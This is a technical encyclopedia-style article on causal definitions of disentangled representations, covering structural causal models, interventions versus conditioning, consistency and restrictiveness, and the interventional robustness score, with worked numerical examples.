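# Causal and interventional definitions of disentanglement

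## Factors, encoders and interventions

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that stands in for a raw observation, such as a photograph or a sound recording. A representation is disentangled when each number corresponds to one of the separate things that vary in the data. For pictures of a single object, those might be its shape, colour, size and position. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) gave an early statement of this goal, recommending that as many of these sources of variation as possible be separated while discarding as little information as practical. Causal definitions of disentanglement define the correspondence by how each number responds when something outside the system changes one property of the object and leaves the others alone.

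Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, explain the appeal of disentanglement with the example of a robot. To grasp an object, the robot needs to know its shape and position, but not its colour. To point at every red object, it needs colour and position. If each property has its own slot in the representation, the robot can build a small, simple model for each task from only the relevant slots. A grasping model built this way keeps working when the objects change colour.

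### From factors to latents

A factor is a variable in the process that produced the data, such as an object's shape. The learner usually does not observe the factors $G_1, \dots, G_K$. It receives only an observation $X = f(G_1, \dots, G_K)$, such as an array of pixels, where $f$ is an unknown mixing function. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) also calls this function the "generator" or "ground-truth decoder". Much of the theory assumes that $f$ is invertible, so that two different settings of the factors never produce the same observation. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this a standard assumption. It fails when, for example, one object completely hides another, because the hidden object's colour then has no effect on the pixels.

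Besides the true process, there are two learned functions. The encoder maps an observation to a vector $Z$, whose coordinates are the latents, and the decoder maps the latents back to an observation. Much of the work on disentanglement uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent. Its training objective combines the error in reconstructing the input with a penalty for how far the distribution of the latents is from a fixed one, usually independent standard normals.

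Accurate reconstruction does not determine what the latents represent. As Suter and colleagues point out, applying any invertible transformation $g$ to the output of an encoder $E$ and undoing it before the decoder $D$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged: $D(g^{-1}(g(E(x)))) = D(E(x))$. An encoder with shape on one axis and colour on the other therefore reconstructs images exactly as well as one whose axes each blend the two. Identifiability theory studies which further assumptions restrict this freedom, though some of it always remains, harmlessly. The factors are unobserved, so their order is arbitrary. The scale of each factor is also arbitrary, because the mixing function can absorb any invertible rescaling of a single coordinate. Theorists therefore aim to recover the factors "up to permutation and elementwise transformation".

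The informal aim is one latent per factor, which can be read in two ways. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, find that some definitions require a change in one latent to correspond to a change in one factor, while others require a change in one factor to move only one latent. If two latents both encode only colour, they meet the first requirement but not the second, because repainting the object moves both. Using more than one latent for a factor is sometimes sensible. An angle, for example, is more naturally described by its sine and cosine together than by one number that jumps at 360 degrees.

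For years, formal definitions of disentanglement were usually statistical. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, assumed that the factors vary independently and therefore asked for latents whose joint distribution is a product, $q(z) = \prod_j q(z_j)$, so that the value of one latent carries no information about another. They conceded that their definition suited synthetic data better than most realistic data. Some recent papers still take the statistical approach. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) defines disentanglement by independence, and *L-VAE* (2025) assumes independent Gaussian sources. But real factors are seldom independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example that taller people have longer feet. Similarly, yellow fruit is shaped like a banana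 far more often than like a strawberry. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, observe that in recordings of human movement, who is moving is correlated with what they are doing, because people have habits. On data like these, an objective that penalises dependence between latents also penalises latents that match the true factors.

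### Structural causal models and do()

The causal approach starts from a description of where the correlations come from. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

$$V_i := f_i(\text{direct causes of } V_i,\ U_i).$$

The noise terms $U_i$ stand for everything the model leaves out and are usually assumed to be independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that such an equation cannot be rearranged as in ordinary algebra, because the variable on the left takes its value from the right and not the reverse.

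An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. Judea Pearl's notation $do(V_i = v)$ denotes the simplest case, which replaces the equation for $V_i$ with the constant $v$. In the graph, this removes all arrows into $V_i$ and keeps the arrows out of it. An intervention doesn't require an experimenter, and a lightning strike could qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process of a suitably external kind, with no essential connection to human action.

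Intervening differs from conditioning, which means selecting the cases where $V_i$ happened to equal $v$. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. One variable has a causal effect on another if setting it to different values changes the other's distribution. Unlike correlation, causal effect is generally not symmetric.

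Two variables can also be correlated because they share a common cause, called a confounder, even if neither affects the other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a toy example with two genes that have the same strong positive correlation with a trait. One gene directly causes the trait, so switching it off reduces the trait, while the other only shares a cause with the trait, so switching it off doesn't change the trait. Scatter plots of each gene against the trait look the same, and further passive measurements of each gene with the trait would not reveal which gene is the cause.

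### Example A: a common cause

A small numerical example shows how a confounder affects a pair of factors. It builds on a remark by Suter and colleagues that the shapes and colours of a robot's training objects may be linked because the 3D printers that make them can print some shapes only in certain colours.

Let the shape $S$ be 0 for a ball and 1 for a cube, and let the colour $C$ be 0 for blue and 1 for red. The printer works through a queue of jobs $J$, half of type 0 and half of type 1. The job type fixes the shape. It also selects the colour, except that one time in ten the wrong cartridge is in the machine:

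$$S := J, \qquad C := \begin{cases} J & \text{with probability } 0.9,\\ 1 - J & \text{with probability } 0.1. \end{cases}$$

Each shape and each colour then makes up half of the output, and the two agree 90% of the time:

| | Blue ($C=0$) | Red ($C=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball ($S=0$) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cube ($S=1$) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Among the cubes in the finished pile, nine in ten are red, since $P(C=1 \mid S=1) = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9$.

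Now an operator overrides the shape setting so that every job, whatever its type, comes out as a cube. The equation for $S$ becomes $S := 1$, and the equations for the job and the colour stay as they were. Half of the new cubes come from jobs of type 1 and are red with probability 0.9. The other half come from jobs of type 0 and are red with probability 0.1. So

$$P(C=1 \mid do(S=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

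Both results average the same two numbers, 0.9 and 0.1, over the two job types, but with different weights. Conditioning on a cube puts all the weight on type 1, because only those jobs yield cubes in the original process. Forcing a cube leaves the jobs evenly split between the two types, which gives 0.5. This is also the share of red objects in the whole pile, so setting the shape has no effect on the colour.

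Blue cubes and red balls are rare, at 5% each, but every combination in the table has some chance of occurring. This assumption is called positivity. A printer that never made a red ball would violate it, and the pile would then contain no evidence of how an encoder handles one.

### Example B: one factor causes another

In the second example there are two continuous factors and an arrow between them:

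$$V_1 := U_1, \qquad V_2 := V_1 + U_2,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent standard normal noises. $V_1$ has variance 1. $V_2$ has variance 2, one unit from $V_1$ and one from its own noise, and the covariance of the pair is 1. The covariance matrix is therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which amounts to a correlation of about 0.71.

Here, intervening on the cause does change the effect. Under $do(V_1 = 5)$, the equation for $V_2$ becomes $V_2 = 5 + U_2$, so the mean of $V_2$ moves from 0 to 5. Conditioning on $V_1 = 5$ gives the same distribution for $V_2$, since nothing confounds the two variables. In the other direction, conditioning and intervening give different results. Among cases where $V_2$ equals 5, $V_1$ averages 2.5, because a high value of the effect is evidence of a high value of the cause. Under $do(V_2 = 5)$, $V_1$ keeps its original distribution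 with mean 0. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) opens with this same matrix, in a dialogue where one speaker has the data but does not know which way the arrow points.

The data cannot show whether $V_1$ causes $V_2$. A model in which $V_2$ comes first and $V_1$ is half of $V_2$ plus suitable noise produces the same covariance matrix, as does one in which a hidden standard normal variable $L$ feeds both, with $V_1 := L$ and $V_2 := L + U_2$. All three models give the same distribution of observations for the undisturbed system, but $do(V_1 = 5)$ raises the mean of $V_2$ to 5 in the original model and leaves it at 0 in the other two.

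### Perfect and soft interventions

Many real changes to a variable are milder than fixing it at a constant. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish "hard" from "soft" interventions. A hard intervention, which the literature on representations mostly calls perfect, cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft, or imperfect, intervention changes how the variable depends on them.

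Schölkopf and colleagues define a perfect intervention as setting the variable to a constant. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses a broader definition that also allows the variable to receive a new random value, provided the distribution of that value does not depend on the variable's former causes. Under this definition, $do(X = x)$ is the special case where the new value is always $x$. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also use the broader definition, as do the examples below.

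In Example B, replacing the second equation by $V_2 := \tilde U_2$, with $\tilde U_2$ a new independent noise, is a perfect intervention on $V_2$ and removes its correlation with $V_1$. Replacing it by $V_2 := 0.5\,V_1 + U_2$ is a soft intervention. The covariance drops from 1 to 0.5, but $V_1$ still affects $V_2$. In Example A, choosing each object's colour by coin toss is a perfect intervention, and shape and colour then agree only 50% of the time. Raising the rate of the cartridge fault from one job in ten to three in ten is a soft intervention, and shape and colour still agree 70% of the time. For $V_1$ there is no difference between perfect and soft interventions, because $V_1$ has no causes in the model.

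*Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* notes that soft interventions are more realistic than perfect ones in many settings. They are also less informative for recovering factors, so theorems often assume perfect interventions. With either kind, the learner typically receives a set of environments, which are separate datasets each collected under one condition. The learner may not know which factor the intervention changed in each environment.

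### Two correlations, two treatments

In both examples, the dataset contains two correlated factors and a method that requires independent latents goes wrong, but the remedies differ. In Example A, the correlation comes from the printer. Shape and colour do not affect each other, so a latent for colour should not change when somebody changes the shape, however strongly the two are correlated in the training data.

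It would be a mistake to ask the same of Example B, because setting $V_1$ changes the factor $V_2$, and a latent that tracks $V_2$ faithfully has to change with it. A latent that did not change would be tracking the noise $U_2 = V_2 - V_1$ instead. Schölkopf and colleagues discuss a real pair of this type, the altitude and average temperature of weather stations, where altitude affects temperature. The analogue of $U_2$ is temperature corrected for altitude, which is independent of altitude but is not what a thermometer measures. The mechanisms in such a system can be independent even though the variables are not, since one can change how temperature responds to altitude without moving any station.

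Treating a correlation correctly therefore requires knowing which kind it is, and Example B shows that observations of the undisturbed system may fit both kinds. Knowing the causal graph or having data from the right interventions would settle the question, but either must first be obtained. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) object that causal assumptions need strong prior knowledge. They give the example of hair length and gender, which are clearly distinct and often correlated but have no well-defined direct causal link. It remains open whether the causal view solves the problem of correlated factors or moves it into assumptions about which factors exist, how they affect one another, and who or what can change one of them alone.

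## The causal definition of disentanglement

Much of the later causal work starts from the definition Suter and colleagues gave in 2019. It draws on the earlier ideas that the mechanisms of a causal system do not depend on one another, and that an agent can discover the factors of a scene by trying to change them one at a time.

### Independent mechanisms and controllable factors

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) studies the smallest causal system, with one cause, one effect and no confounder. The effect is a function of the cause and some noise, and P(effect | cause) describes the mechanism that produces the effect from the cause. The paper assumes that this mechanism and the distribution of the cause carry no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. One of its examples is gene splicing, where the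 basic machinery may be much the same across species although the genomes it works on differ.

The assumption usually fails in the opposite direction. With handwritten digits, the writer's intention causes the image. If people draw a 7 the same way in prices and in postcodes, P(image | digit) is stable, but P(digit | image) still varies because, by Bayes' rule, it also depends on how common each digit is. A smudge that could be a 1 or a 7 is more likely to be a 7 in a document full of sevens. An encoder works in this less stable direction, from the image back to its causes.

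The second idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) proposed that some factors are things an agent can change separately, such as the position of an object it can push. The method trains an autoencoder together with one policy (a rule for choosing actions) per latent, and rewards each policy for changing its own latent and no other. If an action $a$ turns observation $x$ into $x'$, its selectivity for latent $k$ is

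$$\text{sel}(x, a, k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|z_k(x') - z_k(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x') - z_j(x)|}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the possible outcomes of the action. An action that moves latent 1 by two units and latent 2 by half a unit has a selectivity of 0.8 for latent 1. In the simplest test, the agent could push a small square up, down, left or right on a grid of 12 by 12 pixels. The latents came to match the square's horizontal and vertical position, which the agent never observed directly. A plain autoencoder reconstructed the images properly too, but without separate latents for the two coordinates. Training still worked when up to half of the agent's moves failed or were replaced by random ones. The selectivity reward can only find factors that the agent is able to move, so the method relies on the reconstruction error to capture the rest.

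Suter and colleagues present their definition as reflecting both ideas, but it is stricter than independence of mechanisms because it also requires that no factor affects another. Altitude and temperature, for example, can satisfy independence of mechanisms but not this definition, because altitude affects temperature.

### The disentangled process

Let $J = (J_1, \dots, J_L)$ be the confounders, as in Example A. Suter and colleagues call a causal process disentangled if a structural causal model of the following form describes it:

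$$J := N_J, \qquad G_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, N_i) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, K, \qquad X := f(G_1, \dots, G_K, N_X).$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$, the direct causes of factor $i$, may include any of the confounders but none of the other factors. The noise terms are independent of one another. The factors jointly produce the observation, and the confounders affect it only through the factors. Example A has this form, with the job type as the confounder. Example B does not, because $V_1$ appears in the equation for $V_2$.

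Under this definition, the factors can be correlated to any degree, but they become independent once the values of all the confounders are known. In Example A, every object from a job of type 1 is a cube, and its colour depends only on the cartridge fault. The mechanism $p(x \mid g)$, which gives the appearance of an object with given factors, also stays the same when the distribution of the factors changes. For example, a camera photographs a red cube in the same way whether red cubes are common or rare. Finally, the factors contain all the information about the confounders that is relevant to the observation, so someone who knows an object's shape and colour learns nothing more about its picture from the job type.

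Observing the data can also make factors dependent. If a photographed wall looks mid-grey, learning that the light was strong makes dark paint more likely, even if light and paint are unrelated in general. This does not happen when the mixing function is invertible and noise-free, because the observation then determines every factor.

The central property concerns interventions. For any two different factors,

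$$p(g_i \mid do(G_j = g_j)) = p(g_i),$$

while $p(g_i \mid g_j)$ may well differ from $p(g_i)$. For red cubes in Example A, the two values were 0.5 and 0.9. *On Causally Disentangled Representations* (2021), which adopts the same definition, adds that the whole effect of a factor on the data must run along the direct arrow from that factor to $X$, since it cannot pass through another factor.

This structure also makes it possible to calculate some effects of interventions from observational data. Normally one would correct for the confounder, but here nobody may have recorded it. The remaining factors, written $G_{-j}$, can take its place:

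$$p(x \mid do(G_j = g_j)) = \int p(x \mid g_j, g_{-j})\, p(g_{-j})\, dg_{-j}.$$

$G_{-j}$ is a valid adjustment set because every route from a confounder to the data that avoids $G_j$ passes through one of the other factors, and none of those factors is an effect of $G_j$. The formula weights the values of the other factors by their overall frequencies, whereas conditioning on $G_j$ would shift those frequencies.

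The table illustrates the difference using two latents for Example A, one equal to the colour $C$ and one that blends shape and colour equally. It compares the gap in each latent's mean between cubes and balls in the original pile with the gap given by the adjustment formula.

| Latent | Cubes minus balls in the pile | $do(S=1)$ minus $do(S=0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
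| $0.5\,S + 0.5\,C$ | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |

In the pile, both latents seem to depend heavily on shape, but after adjustment only the blended one does. The calculation requires labels for both factors and some blue cubes and red balls, because the formula uses $p(x \mid g_j, g_{-j})$ for every combination. If there is no confounding, adjustment is unnecessary because conditioning and intervening give the same distribution of observations.

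The calculation also depends on the rule that no factor affects another. In Example B, $do(V_1 = 5)$ moves the mean of $V_2$ from 0 to 5, but the formula would keep $V_2$ at its old distribution.

### From the process to the encoder

So far the definition describes the world and says nothing about a neural network. Example A is a disentangled process whatever encoder somebody later trains on the pictures, including one whose latents all blend shape and colour. Suter and colleagues therefore add a second step. They treat the encoder as one more mechanism, downstream of the data, and define the effect of an intervention on a latent as

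$$p(z_l \mid do(G_j = g_j)) := \int q(z_l \mid x)\, p(x \mid do(G_j = g_j))\, dx,$$

where $q(z_l \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution for latent $l$. In the simplest case, with one latent per factor, $Z_i$ should contain the information in $G_i$, and interventions on any other factor should leave $Z_i$ unmoved. Their interventional robustness score measures how nearly an encoder meets the requirement of staying unmoved. Hu and Chen state a similar goal for labelled attributes, asking for a representation that changes only when its own attribute changes.

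An encoder has to meet both requirements, because a latent that always equals zero also stays the same under every intervention. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, make the same point in a setting where every combination of factors is possible. They call an encoder modular if each latent is a function of only one factor, and explicit if the factors can be recovered from the latents. A constant encoder is modular but carries no information about the factors, while a rotation of the true factors is explicit even though its latents mix them. They prove that when both properties hold, each factor can be recovered from its own latent alone.

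Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, restate the definition for the latents themselves. They put $Z_1, \dots, Z_d$ in the place of the factors in the structural causal model, so that the latents share confounders, generate the data and do not affect one another. The condition becomes

$$P(Z_j \mid do(Z_{-j} = z_{-j})) = P(Z_j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and every value } z_{-j}.$$

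Wang and Jordan give the example of animal pictures, with one latent for fur colour and one for the number of legs. The animal's genes affect both, so the two are correlated, but the representation still counts as disentangled. The restatement removes the true factors from the formula, which helps when they are unlabelled. However, it only makes sense for latents that correspond to features that generate the data, because an encoder computes its latents from a finished picture. Wang and Jordan also point out that observational data are generally not enough to estimate the left-hand side, because the confounder is unobserved. They instead use what the condition implies about the support of the latents, which can be checked without interventions.

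These definitions clearly handle correlated factors better than statistical independence does. *C-Disentanglement* (2023) observes that forcing latents to be independent amounts to assuming that the factors have no confounder, which rules out correlated latents that are causally disentangled. The causal definition allows them, but applying it requires knowing or finding out what would happen under an intervention.

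### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, drew on Suter and colleagues' definition but replaced interventions with resampling. They also separated two properties that are easy to confuse. Suppose a decoder draws objects from three latents, which are meant to control size, shape and colour respectively. The first latent is consistent with size if the size never changes while that latent is fixed. It is restricted to size if changing that latent alone changes nothing except the size.

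Neither property implies the other. Consider a decoder that produces

$$\text{size} = z_1, \qquad \text{shape} = z_2, \qquad \text{colour} = z_1 + z_3.$$

Fixing $z_1$ fixes the size, so $z_1$ is consistent with size, but changing $z_1$ also changes the colour, so it is not restricted to size. Now suppose that size is $z_1 + z_2$, shape is $z_2$ and colour is $z_3$. Changing $z_1$ affects only the size, so $z_1$ is restricted to size, but it is not consistent with size because $z_2$ also affects the size.

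To make this precise, let $D$ be the decoder, $I$ a set of indices and $z_{-I}$ the latents outside that set. The inverse $f^{-1}$ of the mixing function reads the true factors off a picture, and $f^{-1}_I$ gives those in $I$. For consistency, draw $z_I$ once and then draw the other latents twice, independently, from $p(z_{-I} \mid z_I)$. The latents in $I$ are consistent with the factors in $I$ if

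$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f^{-1}_I(D(z_I, z_{-I})) - f^{-1}_I(D(z_I, z'_{-I}))\big\|^2 = 0.$$

For restrictiveness, draw $z_{-I}$ once and $z_I$ twice from $p(z_I \mid z_{-I})$, and require that the other factors do not change:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f^{-1}_{-I}(D(z_I, z_{-I})) - f^{-1}_{-I}(D(z'_I, z_{-I}))\big\|^2 = 0.$$

Shu and colleagues say that latents disentangle their factors if they are both consistent with them and restricted to them.

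These formulas test a decoder. The encoder version exchanges the roles of factors and latents. It draws the factors in $I$ once and the others twice from the true process, and checks that the latents in $I$ do not move:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|E_I(f(g_I, g_{-I})) - E_I(f(g_I, g'_{-I}))\big\|^2 = 0.$$

This is close to the condition on the encoder in the previous subsection, but testing it only requires pairs of observations that share the factors in $I$, without setting any factor. Such pairs can also be used for training, with separate guarantees.

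Although the two properties are logically separate, they tend to occur together. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with six factors, training each one for only one of the two properties on particular factors. Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across the models. The training signal did not guarantee this correlation, so they attribute it to the models' built-in tendencies, but they leave the reason for it open. They suspect that it misled earlier researchers into believing that labels for one factor are enough to disentangle it, when such labels guarantee only consistency.

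### Rules for combining the properties

Consistency on one set of indices is the same as restrictiveness on the remaining indices. For example, if fixing the latents for size and shape fixes the size and shape, then changing only the colour latent cannot affect either. Shu and colleagues add that if consistency holds on two sets, it also holds on their union and intersection, and the same is true of restrictiveness. They call the whole system a calculus of disentanglement.

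For example, consistency on {1, 2} and on {2, 3} gives consistency on {2}. With the numbering above, consistency on size and shape means that changing the colour latent alone leaves the shape unchanged. Consistency on shape and colour means that changing the size latent alone also leaves the shape unchanged. Any change to both the size and colour latents can be split into steps that each change only one of them, so the shape should stay the same throughout.

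The last step requires every intermediate combination to lie in the support. The paper's appendix calls the necessary condition zig-zag connectedness. Any two points of the support that differ only in the coordinates in $I$ and $J$ (here a second set of indices) must have a path between them that stays inside the support and changes only coordinates in $I$ or only coordinates in $J$ at each step. For continuous variables, the condition applies to the interior of the support, so a path along its edge does not count. The proofs also assume that the factors can be recovered exactly from the observation and that the encoder and decoder are suitably continuous.

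The condition can fail when factors are correlated. Suppose all small objects are dark and all large ones are light, with nothing in between, and a decoder handles size and colour correctly but swaps balls and cubes for large objects. The same shape latent then gives a ball when the object is small and a cube when it is large. Resampling only the size latent keeps the object in its group, because the colour latent is fixed and determines the group. Resampling only the colour latent also keeps it there, because size is fixed. The decoder therefore passes the tests on {1, 2} and {2, 3} but fails on {2}, since resampling size and colour together can turn a ball into a cube. A few small, light objects would be enough to expose the error, because they would connect the two groups.

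The intersection rule for consistency and the union rule for restrictiveness need this condition. The appendix proves the union rule for consistency without it, and the intersection rule for restrictiveness then follows by taking complements. As a result, consistency on each individual factor gives full disentanglement whatever the shape of the support, but restrictiveness on each individual factor does so only if the support is suitably connected.

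### Resampling compared with intervening

Shu and colleagues argue that their properties still work when factors are correlated, unlike scores based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If size and colour are correlated, even a perfect size latent carries information about colour, so a mutual-information score penalises it. It still passes the consistency test, because it doesn't change while size stays the same. Zhang and Sugiyama note that definitions based on mutual information also assume a fixed distribution of the factors, though this distribution may differ between training and testing.

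But resampling can only produce combinations that occur in the data. Suppose the printer in Example A never loads the wrong cartridge, so that every cube is red and every ball is blue. Take an encoder whose supposed colour latent depends only on the shape. To test its consistency with colour, we fix the colour at red and draw the shape twice. Both draws give a cube, so the latent does not change and the encoder passes. Any deterministic encoder would pass this test, because the two pictures are identical.

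The problem grows with the correlation. Shu and colleagues score consistency from 0 to 1. They divide the latent's expected squared change between observations that share the factor by its expected squared change between any two observations, and subtract the result from 1. The latent that mistakes shape for colour scores 0 when shape and colour are independent. With the original 10% fault rate, it scores $1 - 0.18/0.5 = 0.64$. At a fault rate of 1% it scores 0.96, and with no faults it scores 1. The latent still fails the exact yes-or-no condition at any fault rate above zero, even as its score approaches 1.

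The result of an intervention does not depend on the fault rate. If an operator switches the shape from ball to cube, the latent moves from 0 to 1, even if the printer has never made a blue cube. The interventional definition therefore remains meaningful under perfect correlation, but the adjustment formula cannot be used because the pile contains no blue cubes from which to estimate $p(x \mid \text{cube}, \text{blue})$. Someone then has to carry out the intervention or make a further assumption.

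### What the ban on effects between factors excludes

Requiring that no factor affects another excludes many ordinary pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Wang and Jordan give the example of animal pictures with two features, whether the animal is a rabbit and whether the background is the sea. They count these features as entangled because rabbits do not live in the sea, so the first limits the second. A representation that captured both features perfectly, each in its own latent, would therefore fail the definition even though the encoder made no mistake.

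Applying the condition to Example B anyway favours a latent for the noise $U_2$ over a faithful latent for $V_2$, because setting $V_1$ moves only the faithful latent. Holding the latent's own factor, $V_2$, fixed during the test reverses the result, because changing $V_1$ then moves only the latent for $U_2$.

The consistency test of Shu and colleagues always holds the latent's own factor fixed, so it does not need the ban. Given $V_2$, the variance of $V_1$ is 0.5, so two independent draws of $V_1$ have an expected squared difference of 1. The latent for $U_2$ changes by the same amount and fails the test, while the latent for $V_2$ passes. However, the test does not use the causal graph, so it does not distinguish the correlations in Examples A and B and cannot be used to predict which other factors will change when somebody changes one.

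Some recent methods keep the causal graph but drop the ban on factors causing one another. In *FlexCausal* (2026), an intervention on one latent may also change the latents downstream of it in the graph, but the rest must stay the same. This requires a causal graph. The ban can seem to avoid that requirement because one can always choose different factors, but whether a process counts as disentangled then depends on that choice. Example B satisfies the definition of Suter and colleagues if the factors are $V_1$ and $U_2$ instead of $V_1$ and $V_2$, although the data are the same in both descriptions.

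## The interventional robustness score

Trained encoders rarely meet the causal definition exactly, so comparing them requires a measure of how far each one falls short. Suter and colleagues proposed the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how far a latent can move when its own factor stays fixed and the others change, relative to how far it can move when every factor may change.

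### From one intervention to a score

Suppose a latent is meant to represent shape, and we want to know whether it also responds to colour. We set the shape to a cube and record the latent's average value. We then set the colour to blue as well and record the average again. The distance between the two averages is the post-interventional disagreement, or PIDA.

In general, let $L$ be a set of latents, $I$ the indices of the factors of interest and $J$ those of the nuisance factors, which the latents should ignore. Then

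$$\text{PIDA}(L \mid g_I, g_J) = d\big(\mathbb{E}[Z_L \mid do(G_I = g_I)],\ \mathbb{E}[Z_L \mid do(G_I = g_I, G_J = g_J)]\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance, such as the ordinary Euclidean one. Factors in neither set keep their usual distribution.

PIDA depends on which nuisance values we choose. Suter and colleagues take the worst case, the maximal disagreement (MPIDA), and then average it over the factors of interest to get the expected maximal disagreement (EMPIDA):

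$$\text{MPIDA}(L \mid g_I, J) = \sup_{g_J} \text{PIDA}(L \mid g_I, g_J), \qquad \text{EMPIDA}(L \mid I, J) = \mathbb{E}_{g_I}\big[\text{MPIDA}(L \mid g_I, J)\big].$$

The average weights each value of $G_I$ by how often it occurs, whereas a nuisance value can determine the maximum however rare it is.

EMPIDA is in the units of the latent, so doubling the latent doubles it. To remove the units, the score divides by the same quantity with no factor held fixed and all $K$ factors free to change. This is the largest distance between the latent's overall mean and its mean under any combination of factors:

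$$\text{IRS}(L \mid I, J) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMPIDA}(L \mid I, J)}{\text{EMPIDA}(L \mid \varnothing, \{1, \dots, K\})}.$$

A score of 1 means the nuisance factors cannot move the latent, while 0 means they can move it as far as all the factors together. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) likens IRS to $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression explains. Suter and colleagues draw the same comparison, but point out that IRS is based on worst-case deviations instead of variance.

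Because the definition works with sets, users can adapt it to a task. For the grasping robot, colour would be a nuisance factor. If one factor records the source of the data, such as which camera took the picture, and is treated as the only nuisance factor, the score measures how robust the latents are to a change of source. An engineer could then pick the most predictive latents among those above some robustness threshold.

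To measure disentanglement, we take one latent and one factor at a time and treat all the other factors as nuisances. The disentanglement score of latent $l$ is its best result over all the factors:

$$D_l = \max_{i} \ \text{IRS}\big(\{l\} \mid \{i\}, \{1, \dots, K\} \setminus \{i\}\big).$$

The latent is taken to represent the factor that gives the maximum. The score for a whole encoder is an average of the $D_l$, weighted by the denominator of each latent's IRS, so latents that move more get more weight.

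### Estimation from labelled data

Although the definition uses interventions, Suter and colleagues estimate the score from an ordinary dataset of observations labelled with their factors. They rely on the adjustment formula for a disentangled process, which they implement by reweighting. To estimate the mean of a latent after setting some of the factors, they take the observations that already have those values and give observation $n$ the weight

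$$w_n = \frac{p(g_{\text{rest}}^{(n)})}{N\, p(g^{(n)})},$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset, $g^{(n)}$ lists all the factors of the observation and $g_{\text{rest}}^{(n)}$ lists those that nobody is setting. Observed frequencies supply both probabilities. The weights reduce the influence of combinations that confounding has made common. If the factors are independent, all the weights in a group are equal and a plain average is enough.

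For the disentanglement score, only the first of the two means in PIDA needs this correction. In the second, every factor is set, so there is nothing to adjust for, and the mean is the average encoding of the observations with those factor values.

The algorithm encodes each observation once and counts how often each combination occurs. It sorts the observations into groups by their value of $G_I$, splits each group by the value of $G_J$, and computes a weighted mean for every group and subgroup. Within each group, it keeps the largest distance between the group's mean and a subgroup's mean. It then averages these distances over the groups in proportion to their size. With a hash table, finding an observation's group takes roughly constant time, so the total running time grows linearly with $N$.

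However, the number of observations needed can grow much faster. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and each needs enough observations for a stable mean. Suter and colleagues report that the estimate usually works well with one to three factors in each set. Continuous factors must first be divided into bins. Wider bins hold more observations but make the score less sensitive.

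Many benchmark datasets are easier because they contain every combination exactly once and have no noise. There is then no confounding, so conditioning can replace intervening, and each subgroup is a single image. If factor $i$ has $N_i$ possible values, the score becomes

$$D_l = \max_i \left(1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} \max_{x:\, g_i = k} \big|\mathbb{E}[Z_l \mid g_i = k] - E_l(x)\big|}{\max_{x} \big|\mathbb{E}[Z_l] - E_l(x)\big|}\right),$$

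where $k$ runs over the values of factor $i$ and $E_l(x)$ is the value of latent $l$ for image $x$.

### The score in Example A

Take the printer from Example A and an encoder with the latent $Z = S + 0.5\,C$, which responds mainly to shape and partly to colour. When an operator sets the shape to a cube, half of the cubes are still red, so $Z$ averages 1.25. Setting the colour too gives 1 for blue and 1.5 for red, each 0.25 away from that average. The distances for balls are the same, so the expected maximal disagreement is 0.25. With no factor fixed, $Z$ averages 0.75 and ranges from 0 to 1.5, which makes the denominator 0.75. The score for shape is therefore

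$$1 - \frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If we fix the colour instead, changing the shape moves $Z$ by 0.5 in either direction from its average. The score for colour is $1 - 0.5/0.75 = 1/3$. So $D = 2/3$, and the latent is matched to shape. For comparison, shape explains 80% of the variance of $Z$ when the factors are independent.

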